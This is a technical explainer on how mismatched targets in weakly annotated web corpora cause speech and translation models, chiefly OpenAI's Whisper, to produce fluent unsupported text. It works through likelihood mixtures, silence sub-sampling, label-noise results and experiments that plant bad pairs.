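# Weakly annotated web data as a cause of hallucination in speech and text models

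## Weakly annotated corpora and what counts as hallucination

Speech recognisers, translation systems and automatic summarisers learn from pairs of a source (a recording, a sentence or an article) and the target text that the model must produce from it. Collections stay small when people write or check every target, and a typical academic speech corpus holds about 1,000 hours. Developers now also gather pairs from the web, up to millions of hours of audio at a time. Nobody compares most of these targets with their sources, and some do not match.

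Models trained on such collections sometimes produce fluent text that the source does not support. A speech recogniser, for example, may transcribe a pause in a conversation as a complete sentence that nobody spoke. The model card for OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*, a speech recogniser that anyone can download, attributes such output to training on "large-scale noisy data". It also offers the hypothesis that the model mixes transcribing the audio with predicting the next word from its general knowledge of language. The card reports no experiment that tests either idea, so it does not establish whether mismatched targets cause the invented text or how much of it they explain compared with other causes.

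### How a sequence-to-sequence model learns from a pair

Most of these models are sequence-to-sequence models, which join two neural networks. An encoder turns the source into a list of vectors. A decoder then writes the target one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the encoder's vectors to choose each one. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper, a family of speech recognisers with this design. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. Software first measures the sound energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 sets of measurements. The encoder merges neighbouring sets and outputs 1,500 vectors, one for each 20 milliseconds.

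For a source $X$ and a target $Y$ of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model assigns the probability

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X).$$

Training is meant to raise the probability that the model gives the target. At each position, the model receives the source and the target's earlier tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target's next token, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. If the next token is "boat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the recording contains the word "boat", so if a website attached the wrong transcript to the recording, training raises the probability of the wrong transcript.

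Without $X$, the formula gives the probability of the next token given the earlier ones, which is the definition of a language model. The decoder is therefore a language model with an extra input. Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model", and they deliberately strengthened its language modelling. In half of the cases they also gave the decoder the transcript text that came before the current clip, hoping that it would learn to resolve unclear audio from context. Bell (2026), in *Weakly supervised training*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, gives an example of how language modelling helps a recogniser. If a sound could be "cut" or "cup", the surrounding words "would you like a … of tea" show that it is "cup". Language modelling also lets a decoder continue with plausible text where the audio doesn't determine the words.

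### Weak annotation and its faults

Annotation is weak when software found or generated the target text and no person checked it against the source. Bell divides training on such data in speech recognition into two kinds. In lightly supervised training, some text about the recording already exists, such as captions, a script, or an edited parliamentary record. In semi-supervised training, a model generates the targets, which are called pseudo-labels.

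Weakly annotated corpora are attractive because they can be very large. SpeechStew, a mixture of seven existing speech datasets, came to 5,140 hours, while Whisper's first corpus had 680,000. Radford and colleagues compared a large Whisper model with a conventional recogniser that did equally well on LibriSpeech, a standard test of clearly read speech. On the other test sets, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. The two models differ in more than their data, but a gain that large has to be weighed against any drawbacks of weak annotation.

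In a mismatched pair, the source does not support some or all of the target. Not every fault in weak annotation produces such a pair, as the examples below show.

| Fault | Example | Unsupported words in the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | A lecture carries the subtitle file of a different lecture | Yes, nearly all |
| Partial transcript | Two people talk for 30 seconds; the target holds one sentence | No, words are missing |
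| Wrong timing | Captions run five seconds late, so a clip's target opens with words from the clip before | Yes, at the edges |
| Machine-written text | A site posts another recogniser's output uncorrected | Wherever that recogniser erred |
| Wrong language | Software labels English speech as Welsh | No, but the label is false |
| Added credits or speaker names | A subtitler's credit appears over closing music | Yes |
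| Over-repeated target | The same sign-off ends thousands of videos | Not necessarily |
| Imbalance | One language fills most of the corpus, and silence is rare | No |

Faults also come together. For broadcast captions, Bell lists inaccurate timing, spoken words that the caption omits, and caption words that nobody said.

The last two rows of the table describe problems that can arise even when the transcripts match the audio. A presenter may say "thanks for watching", but thousands of correctly transcribed copies still teach the decoder to expect the phrase, which is relevant to the subtitle phrases that Whisper invents over silence. Imbalance leaves the model with too little training data in some languages. Radford and colleagues found that the error rate in a language halves for every sixteenfold increase in its training data, and most languages in their corpus had fewer than 1,000 hours.

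### How OpenAI built Whisper's corpus

Of the 680,000 hours, 117,000 were speech in 96 languages other than English with transcripts in the same language, and 125,000 were foreign speech with English translations. That leaves about 438,000 hours of English. Radford and colleagues collected audio that already had a transcript on the internet and trained the model to reproduce the raw text, with little standardisation. They found many poor transcripts when they first inspected the data, so they wrote automatic filters.

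One group of filters was designed to detect machine-written text. A transcript that was all in capitals, all in lower case, or without commas probably came from a speech recogniser. These rules check style rather than accuracy, so they reject an accurate transcript in lower case and accept a wrong one that is well punctuated. Whisper punctuates its output, so the rules would probably miss much of the machine-written text that has reached the web since its release.

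A second check compared languages. One program identified the language of the speech and another that of the text. If they disagreed, the pipeline dropped the pair as a transcription example, but if the text was English, it kept the pair as a translation example. The corpus seemed to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French, Spanish or Russian. Inspection showed that most of this was English audio, misidentified as Welsh, with English captions. Even if the captions were accurate, these pairs taught the model to treat English transcription as translation from Welsh.

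The pipeline also removed near-duplicate transcripts. It then cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within its time span. A caption with the wrong time stamp can therefore be paired with audio that doesn't contain its words.

After training an initial model, Radford and colleagues measured its error rate on each source of training data, sorted the sources by a combination of error rate and size, and inspected them by hand. They still found many partial or badly aligned transcripts, as well as machine-written captions that the filters had let through, and they removed the low-quality sources. This method is efficient for finding bad sources but poor at finding bad pairs scattered through a large source with an acceptable average error rate, and they give no estimate of how many such pairs remained. Early versions of the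 models also guessed at speakers' names because many transcripts included them, a fault that was noticed only in the models' behaviour.

Whisper's training pipeline kept only about one in ten segments without speech, and for these the model had to predict a special no-speech token in place of a transcript. Radford and colleagues do not explain how the pipeline decided that a segment contained no speech. If it relied on the absence of captions, an uncaptioned clip of speech would teach the model to ignore speech, and a clip of music under a subtitler's credit would count as speech, with the credit as its transcript. The token's probability alone could not reliably identify segments without speech, so the team combined it with the model's average confidence in the words it had written. Whisper treats a segment as silent when the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability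 of its tokens falls below −1, or roughly 37% per token.

OpenAI released the Whisper models and the code to run them, but not the corpus. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open AI systems are, lists Whisper's data sources as not fully documented and its training code as undisclosed. The 2022 paper also doesn't report how many hours each filter removed. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a hallucinated sentence appeared in Whisper's training targets, so much of the evidence about its hallucinations has to come from other corpora or from the models' output.

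Later corpora were larger and relied more on machine transcription. OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by the earlier large-v2 model. Four-fifths of the corpus therefore had machine-generated transcripts, which the 2022 filters were meant to remove. OpenAI reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across many languages, so these pseudo-labels did no obvious harm to overall accuracy. However, large-v3 could have been trained on sentences that large-v2 invented, and OpenAI mentions no filter for them in the model card.

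The next release was large-v3-turbo in 2024, which Willison, in *Whisper large-v3-turbo model*, called the first new Whisper model since November 2023. It is large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32 and some further training. The "Training Data" section of OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* model card reads "No information provided", though the introduction repeats the total of more than 5 million hours. In July 2026 OpenAI released two successors for paying customers. *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (OpenAI, 2026) gives no corpus size for either, but it advises customers to check that the new models do not insert hinted keywords that nobody spoke.

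OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027. The downloadable models will remain available after that, and the turbo model's page alone lists 7.8 million downloads in a month. Researchers who need to see the data can use an open pool of 3 million hours of weakly annotated speech assembled by the non-profit institute Ai2.

### Hallucination and mishearing

For models of this kind, hallucination is output that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. For example, a summariser hallucinates if it adds a politician's correct year of birth when the article never gives it.

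Suppose a speaker says "she sold the boat in May". A recogniser that outputs "she sold the coat in May" has made a mishearing error, replacing a spoken word with one that sounds like it. If it outputs "please remember to book your seats early", it has produced a detached hallucination, which is fluent text unrelated to the source. If it outputs "she sold the boat the boat the boat the boat", the hallucination is oscillatory, also called looping, because it repeats words that the source does not repeat. Milder cases, such as "she sold the boat in May because she needed the money", fit neither category. This output starts faithfully but then adds a reason the speaker didn't give.

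Radford and colleagues make much the same distinction without using these terms. Larger versions of Whisper confused similar-sounding words steadily less often. The remaining errors, especially in long recordings, looked unlike human ones. The model got stuck in loops, skipped the first or last words of a segment, or wrote a transcript "entirely unrelated to the actual audio". Skipping words is also an error, but it does not count as hallucination because it adds no unsupported text.

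Repetitive loops are comparatively easy to catch. Repetitive text compresses well, so Whisper's decoder retries whenever gzip compresses its output by a factor of more than 2.4. In *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR*, Zhao and Van Hamme (2025) removed loops from Whisper's transcripts of Flemish television by filtering on length. Both checks miss a sentence that is unrelated to the audio but has ordinary length and wording.

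Hallucination is not always easy to distinguish from mishearing. Bell's lecture reproduces a page from a study in which Whisper misidentified the language of about 0.5% of English files and transcribed them in Spanish, Japanese or other languages. The investigators could not tell at first whether the model was inventing text or spelling out the English sounds in another language. When they looked more closely, some of the transcripts were clearly invented, including the Spanish for "thank you for watching the video".

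### What word error rate counts

The usual score for a recogniser is word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with the correct transcript and counts the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$. With $N$ words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

In one of Bell's examples, the speaker said "he loves your pictures so much" and then "he thinks you're gonna do incredibly well in Milan", 15 words in all. The caption read "he loves your picture he thinks you'll do well in Milan". Two words differ and four are missing, so the WER is (2 + 4 + 0) / 15, or 40%. If a recogniser got all 15 words right and then added "thank you for watching the video", the six insertions would also give a WER of 40%. The two transcripts would get the same score, even though the caption fairly condenses what the man said and the other transcript contains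 a sentence nobody said.

Averaging WER over a whole test set also hides hallucinations. Zhao and Van Hamme tested on about 2,600 utterances whose correct transcripts came to 76,684 words, and their best system reached a WER of 10.34%, or about 7,900 errors. One invented sentence of eight words would raise that to 10.35%. A hundred such sentences, each in a different utterance, would spoil nearly 4% of the utterances but raise the WER only to about 11.4%. A reader could easily attribute that difference to accents or background noise.

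WER has the same limitation as a measure of training data. Zhao and Van Hamme scored the broadcaster's subtitles against the verbatim transcripts and got a WER of 34.3%. This shows that the subtitles are unsuitable as exact targets, but not how many of them contain words that nobody said, since subtitlers shorten speech so that viewers can read along. The breakdown by type of error is more informative. When Zhao and Van Hamme trained large-v3 further on its own transcripts, its WER rose from 13.07% to 21.49%. The model got worse mainly by leaving out speech, as deletions made up more than 80% of the errors.

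Translation researchers commonly use BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Whisper scored only 13 on Welsh after training on mislabelled Welsh data. Like WER, BLEU is calculated over a whole test set, so one invented sentence barely changes the score.

WER is undefined on non-speech audio (silence, music or noise in which nobody speaks) because the correct transcript is empty and $N$ is therefore zero. Tests on such audio need a different measure, such as the share of clips for which the recogniser outputs any text.

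Insertions also deserve separate attention because, according to Bell, the errors caused by poorly filtered, weakly annotated speech depend on the model's design. Recognisers that use hidden Markov models, an older statistical method, often drop words when trained on mismatched pairs, while encoder-decoder models tend to insert words.

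## Why fitting mismatched pairs yields fluent, unsupported text

The effect of mismatched pairs is easiest to calculate in an ideal case, where data are unlimited and a very flexible network reaches the lowest possible loss.

### The best fit under maximum likelihood

For a source $x$, let $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the share of training pairs with that source whose target is $y$. The model's average loss on those pairs is

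$$-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x) = H(p_{\text{data}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's distribution lies from the data's, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. The best fit under maximum likelihood, which is the name for this way of training, is therefore an exact copy of the data's distribution. Splitting the pairs into clean and mismatched ones gives

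$$p^*(y \mid x) = (1 - e(x))\,p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x) + e(x)\,q(y \mid x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the share of mismatched pairs among inputs like $x$, and $q$ is the distribution of their targets. A model that draws its outputs at random from $p^*$ hallucinates on a share $e(x)$ of such inputs.

The model cannot lower its loss by ignoring the bad targets. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out that a model incurs an infinite loss if it gives zero probability to even one target in the data. They also show that a less flexible model can do worse than the formula suggests. They fitted a single bell curve to a main group of valid values around 0 and a group of higher, invalid values. The curve with the lowest loss peaked at about 3, between the two groups, where the data had few values of either kind.

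Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because $e(x)$ is a proportion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a bound that implies the same for language models, since any fixed rate of noise in the training data leaves a minimum risk of hallucination, however large the dataset.

The share $e(x)$ also varies between kinds of input. In an invented corpus of one million pairs, 10,000 (1%) are mismatched. If 5,000 of the recordings contain only music, and 3,000 of those are wrongly paired with text, then $e(x)$ is 60% for music and about 0.7% for everything else. The best-fitting model would write text for most of the music, although a developer who knew only the overall rate would expect few problems.

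No two recordings are identical, so "inputs like $x$" means recordings that the encoder represents with similar vectors. A network that memorised each bad pair separately could still transcribe similar recordings correctly. Whisper had little opportunity to memorise pairs this way because it was trained for only two to three passes over its corpus, and Radford and colleagues did not consider overfitting a large concern.

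### Why the unsupported text is fluent

The targets in $q$ are mostly real captions from other moments or other recordings, so a model that fits them learns to produce fluent captions. If a faulty pipeline attached captions to recordings at random, $q$ would be the distribution of all captions, regardless of the audio. The best-fitting model would then be a mixture of a faithful transcriber and a language model that doesn't use the recording.

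The formula also explains why a model that starts to hallucinate tends to finish the sentence. Let $w_t$ be the probability that a pair is mismatched, given its source and the target's tokens before position $t$. By Bayes' rule,

$$w_t = \frac{e(x)\,q(y_{<t} \mid x)}{e(x)\,q(y_{<t} \mid x) + (1 - e(x))\,p_{\text{clean}}(y_{<t} \mid x)}.$$

The best-fitting decoder draws its next token from $q$ with weight $w_t$ and from the clean distribution with weight $1 - w_t$. Suppose that 1% of pairs like this one are mismatched, and that "thanks" opens 20% of the mismatched targets but only one in 10,000 of the clean ones. Then $w_t$ rises from 1% before the first word to 95% after the model writes "thanks", and the rest of the sentence will almost certainly come from $q$ too.

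Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, observed this pattern in a translation model whose training data included pairs with an untranslated copy of the source sentence as the target. Such a copy isn't a hallucination, because it adds nothing unsupported, but the same mathematics applies. Their English–French model gave the first copied word a probability that matched the share of copies in the training data. After copying three tokens, it was almost certain to continue copying.

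### Silence, with invented numbers

Suppose a speech corpus contains 1,000 segments in which nobody speaks. Of these, 900 have an empty target, 60 have the target "Thanks for watching", and 40 have other text. The best-fitting model gives an empty transcript a probability of 90% for such segments. If the developers instead train on only some of the segments with empty targets but all of those with text, that probability falls below 90%.

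| Empty segments kept | Number kept | Probability of silence | Probability of "Thanks for watching" | Probability of other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| 1 in 15 | 60 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 31% | 41% | 28% |

Keeping one in ten cuts the probability of silence to about 47%, even though the corpus contains no more bad pairs than before. If the developers keep fewer than 1 in 15, the sign-off becomes the most likely output. With one in ten kept, filtering out the 60 sign-offs would raise the probability of silence to 69%.

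A decoder that picks one token at a time can switch to text even sooner. At the start of a transcript, Whisper predicts either the language of the speech or the special no-speech token. If all 100 texts in the example are in English, the English token appears in 100 examples. It becomes more likely than the no-speech token once the developers keep fewer than one in nine of the empty segments, which leaves fewer than 100.

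Radford and colleagues say only that they included segments without speech "with sub-sampled probability". They don't give the rate, so it was wrong to state earlier that Whisper's pipeline kept about one in ten of these segments. They also don't say how many of the segments were paired with text. The example shows how sub-sampling can cause hallucination, but not how much of Whisper's hallucination it causes.

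Whisper's silence check would not catch the sign-off in this example. The check treats a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability per token is below −1. If one in ten empty segments is kept, the no-speech probability is only 0.47. If all of them are kept, it is 0.9, but the average log-probability is too high. The sign-off appears in 60% of the segments that carry text, so its total log-probability is about −0.5, which averages to −0.17 or closer to zero over at least three tokens. A phrase that recurs in bad targets can therefore pass a check based on the model's confidence.

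### Repeated and unique wrong targets

Most systems search for the most likely output rather than sampling at random, so the distribution of the bad targets matters as well as their number. If 100 bad pairs share one target sentence, that sentence receives all of their probability, whereas 100 different sentences would each receive a hundredth of it and rarely be more likely than the correct answer. The formula therefore predicts that models will copy repeated wrong targets word for word but seldom reproduce unique ones. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found this difference when they added both kinds of bad pair to a clean corpus.

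Many correct answers can also share the probability, leaving each with little. A sentence has many good translations, and Ott and colleagues found that 10,000 random outputs from their model covered only about a quarter of its total probability. Suppose that 98% of the training pairs for some kind of sentence are correct, divided evenly among 200 wordings, and the other 2% are copies of the source. A model that fits these pairs gives each correct wording a probability of 0.49% and the copy 2%, so the copy is the most likely single output.

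In the real translation data that Ott and colleagues examined, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs were copies, meaning the target sentence repeated the source. Their English–French model copied the source in 2.6% of its outputs when it took the most likely word at each step, and in 3.5% when it used beam search with 20 candidates. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once and extends the most probable ones. A wider beam is more likely to keep the improbable first word of a copy. The words after it are nearly certain, so the complete copy ends up with the highest overall probability.

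The choice of search method can amplify a fault in the data. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that when the translation simply copied the source sentence in about 10% of training pairs, beam search produced about 50% copies. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many outputs and picks the one most similar to the rest, produced fewer than 10% from the same model. Correct translations resemble one another even when their wording differs, so this method tends to pick one of them.

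A clear recording has few acceptable transcripts, so the correct one gets nearly all of the probability that comes from correctly matched pairs. A wrong sentence can become the most likely output only if it makes up about half of the training targets for similar audio. This is unlikely for ordinary speech in a well-covered language, but more plausible for closing music.

Looping is harder to explain this way. A model that fit its training data as well as possible would repeat words only as often as the target texts do, and few captions repeat one phrase over and over. Loops must come mainly from the ways real models fall short of that fit, such as exposure bias, which arises because a decoder is trained on correct earlier words but in use must build on the words it has generated.

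### Facts that the source does not contain

A true target can still teach a model to hallucinate if the source text doesn't support it. Kang and Hashimoto give the example of a news headline that says Microsoft made a software upgrade available on Thursday. The model must produce the headline from the opening of the article, which doesn't mention a day. They checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text.

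The source doesn't give the day, so the model can at best learn how often such headlines name one and which days are most common. If a fifth of them name a weekday, the best-fitting model, sampled at random, will name a weekday in a fifth of the headlines it generates. Those weekdays will often be wrong, even though every headline in the training data was right. Checking whether the training headlines are true would not reveal this problem, because it comes from information missing from the source.

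Whisper learned to output guesses at speakers' names because some of its training transcripts included names, which can rarely be inferred from 30 seconds of audio. Radford and colleagues briefly trained the models further on transcripts without speaker labels, and the guessing stopped. They report no figures, but this is direct evidence that the labels caused the guessing.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes a similar effect in question answering. When a language model is asked a question beyond its knowledge, its wrong answers tend to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data (the examples used for a later round of training). This suggests that developers could teach a model to respond "I don't know" by pairing those unfamiliar questions with that answer. The nearest equivalent for a speech recogniser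 is to pair audio that contains no words with an empty transcript.

### When wrong labels cancel out

There is good evidence that neural networks can tolerate very many wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so of every 101 labels, about 11 were correct and about 10 named each of the nine wrong digits. Their best network still classified 91% of test images correctly.

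This agrees with the mixture formula. The best fit gives the correct digit a probability of 11/101 and each wrong digit 10/101, so the network's top choice, the only one scored, is still correct. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. With $K$ classes and errors spread evenly among them, suitable networks approach the best possible accuracy as their training data grow, provided that the probability of a wrong label stays below $(K-1)/K$. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels were wrong in the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues. There are so many possible sentences that a recogniser could tolerate almost any proportion of wrong captions if the errors were spread evenly over all of them.

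Real captions are spread less evenly. Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors concentrated on particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the most frequent wrong digit was about as common as the right one. In the silence example, the sign-off reaches that point at 1 in 15.

Their label errors also depended only on the digit, so a smudged 3 was no more likely to have a wrong label than a clear one. In speech corpora, errors probably cluster on particular kinds of audio, such as music under a subtitler's credit. In an experiment closer to this situation, they added images of pure white noise with random labels to a set of ordinary photographs, and accuracy did not fall. But the test set consisted of photographs, so the result doesn't show what the network predicted for white noise. Similarly, a recogniser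 could do well on a benchmark made up entirely of speech and still output sentences for silence.

Tolerating label noise also requires enough clean examples. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean labels with ten noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 with fifty. A language with only a few hours of speech in the corpus may have too few clean examples even if its captions are no worse than those in English.

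Finally, errors cancel out only if the system chooses the most likely answer. If the digit network had drawn its answers at random from the best-fit distribution, about 89% would have been wrong. Whisper starts by choosing the most likely tokens, but if their average log-probability falls below −1 or the text is too repetitive, it decodes the segment again at a higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The temperature rises in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0, where Whisper draws tokens according to their probabilities. Low-probability text learned from bad pairs is therefore most likely to appear in the segments where the model is least confident.

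### Errors that remain when the data are clean

Models can invent text even without training on mismatched pairs. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some language models must produce falsehoods even if they train only on true statements. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule can predict from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

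The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that every training document is true, and that possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. It also assumes that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true. The model writes without a prompt and is calibrated, meaning that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real documents with that same probability, on average.

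Suppose a million training documents each state a lunch, and half of them state one that appears nowhere else. By a result known as the Good–Turing estimate, about half of all new documents will then state a lunch that the training data lack. A calibrated model must match this by giving about half of its probability to unseen lunches. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of the possibilities are false, so about half of what it writes is false. With probability of at least 99%,

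$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents $n$, $|F|$ is the number of facts and $|H|$ the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate does not exceed $\widehat{MF}$, so nobody can raise the bound much. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns confirmed the predicted relationship in simulations.

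Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer prompts. They compare writing a valid answer with the task of judging whether a given answer is valid. The test for the judging task contains valid answers and randomly chosen errors in equal parts, and the language model itself serves as the judge: it accepts an answer if it gives that answer a high enough probability. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong judgements, the share of wrong answers that the model writes satisfies

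$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the valid and wrong answers to prompt $c$, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the model classifies dates as right or wrong no better than chance, almost every answer it generates is wrong.

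The bound requires $\delta$ to be small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the answers it accepts, rescaling them would reduce its loss. The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable for every system, because later training can increase $\delta$, and a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates.

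Their proof assumes error-free training data, and they expect real data to produce higher error rates. They name "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause but don't analyze it formally. Their theorem thus shows how errors can remain when $e(x)$ is zero, and the mixture formula describes what mismatched pairs add.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also argue that tests based on accuracy reward guessing in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. Word error rate (WER) similarly rewards guessing when someone is speaking. Omitting an unclear word counts as one error, as does guessing it wrongly, but a correct guess adds no error. A developer who selects models by WER will therefore tend to favour those that guess.

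### How far the proofs apply when a source is given

The 2025 theorem can be applied to speech by treating the recording as the prompt and any transcript the recording supports as a valid answer. The inequality still holds, but its lower bound can be close to zero, because a good recogniser can tell whether a sentence matches a clear recording, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ small. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict or go beyond a source it has been given, because a system could check each output against the source and discard those that fail. By this reasoning, clean data do not force a recogniser to output a sentence when the recording is silent.

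Researchers also cannot estimate a recogniser's hallucination rate by counting the recordings that occur only once in a corpus. Almost every recording is unique, so this method would imply that nearly all transcripts are invented. The estimate works for birthdays because one person's birthday gives no information about another's. But the word "boat" sounds much the same in thousands of recordings, so a model can learn it from some of them and recognise it in the rest.

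The definition of a fact causes a further difficulty. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the original framework counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the distribution of training documents, whether or not it is true. If a web corpus attaches a subtitler's credit to silence, the framework would not count that credit as a hallucination, even though the audio contains no such words.

The theorems are more informative when the source does not determine the answer. Audio alone may not show whether a speaker's name is spelled Catherine or Katherine, and a word under loud applause may be unrecoverable. Clean data do not supply the missing information, so a model that must write something will sometimes be wrong.

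A model can also lose information that its source contains. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", but if the sentence begins with "He", the right completion is "his mind". The first word is not one of the two the model uses to predict the pronoun, so it gets at least half of these completions wrong, however clean its training data. A speech recogniser has the same problem when its encoder loses a quiet word, and better transcripts would help only if training on them taught the encoder to preserve it.

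## Experiments that add mismatched pairs to a clean corpus

The mixture formula describes an ideal model, and a real network may hallucinate more or less than the formula predicts. Researchers can test this by training the same network twice, once on a clean corpus and once on that corpus plus mismatched pairs they create. The two runs differ only in the added pairs, so a clear increase in hallucination must come from them.

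### Four patterns of bad pairs

Raunak and colleagues began with 160,000 German–English pairs from IWSLT 2014, a corpus of translated talks. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs, about 12% of the total, built from WMT 2014, a larger corpus of parliamentary debates, news and web text. Every added pair was wrong. The four versions of the experiment differed only in how often sources and targets recurred:

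- Unique sources, unique targets: 21,000 different source sentences, each with its own unrelated target.
- Unique sources, repeated targets: 21,000 different source sentences share 21 targets, so each target appears 1,000 times.
- Repeated sources, unique targets: 21 source sentences appear 1,000 times each, with a different unrelated target every time.
- Repeated sources, repeated targets: 21 wrong pairs appear 1,000 times each.

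Web data can contain all of these mismatches. For example, a subtitler's credit that appears on thousands of different clips is a repeated target with unique sources, and a theme tune captioned differently in every episode is a repeated source with unique targets.

The team trained a 42-million-parameter model on each mixture and another on the clean pairs alone. They scored every model on held-out talks, then examined its translations of 21 WMT sentences by hand. The table gives the German-to-English results, and the last three columns are counts out of 21. A dash marks a figure they do not report.

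| Added pairs | BLEU on talks | Hallucinations | Copies of a training target | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique sources, unique targets | 33.75 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique sources, repeated targets | 33.26 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Repeated sources, unique targets | 34.03 | – | 0 | 16 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 33.89 | 21 | 21 | – |

BLEU on the talks stayed within 0.4 points of the clean model in every case, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the hallucinations. With repeated targets, 38% of the outputs for the 21 sentences were word-for-word copies of a training target. One German sentence about an unpleasant situation was translated as a remark by a football player about a victory. With repeated sources and unique targets, 76% of the outputs looped, in phrases such as "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades".

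Those percentages come from 21 sentences and one trained model per pattern. If the sentences were a random sample, the copying rate could be from about 21% to 59% and the looping rate from 55% to 89%. When the team trained models in the opposite direction, from English to German, copies fell from eight to two and loops from 16 to ten. The clean model produced no copies or loops, so the effects are real, but the rates are very rough.

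The choice of test sentences also matters. In the two versions with repeated sources, each of the 21 test sentences had appeared in the training data 1,000 times with contradictory targets. The 76% therefore describes inputs for which the training data contained no correct target. In the versions with unique sources, the test sentences were absent from the training data, but every WMT sentence in it had a wrong target. In the mixture formula, $e(x)$ was close to 100% for this kind of text and zero for talks, which explains why BLEU on the talks barely changed.

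The real models did better than the formula would predict for such text. With unique sources and targets, 14 of the 21 outputs were not hallucinations, presumably because the network applied what it had learned from the talks to similar words in the WMT sentences.

The loops are harder to explain. Raunak and colleagues suggest that having many targets for one source makes the decoder unstable, but they did not test this. One plausible explanation is that a source with 1,000 unrelated targets carries no information about the next word, so the decoder works as a language model without an input. Language models often repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely continuation.

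### Memorised pairs

The same team ran another experiment on the clean corpus, with no planted pairs at all. They wanted to know whether a model is more likely to hallucinate on examples that it has memorised. Their measure compares models that trained on a given pair with models that did not:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \notin S].$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs a model trained on, and $M_i$ measures how closely the model's translation of source $i$ matches the target. If the match averages 0.9 for models trained on the pair and 0.3 for models that weren't, the memorisation value is 0.6. A value near zero means models translate the sentence about equally well without training on the pair. Raunak and colleagues estimated the values from ten models, each trained on a random 101,000 of the 160,000 pairs.

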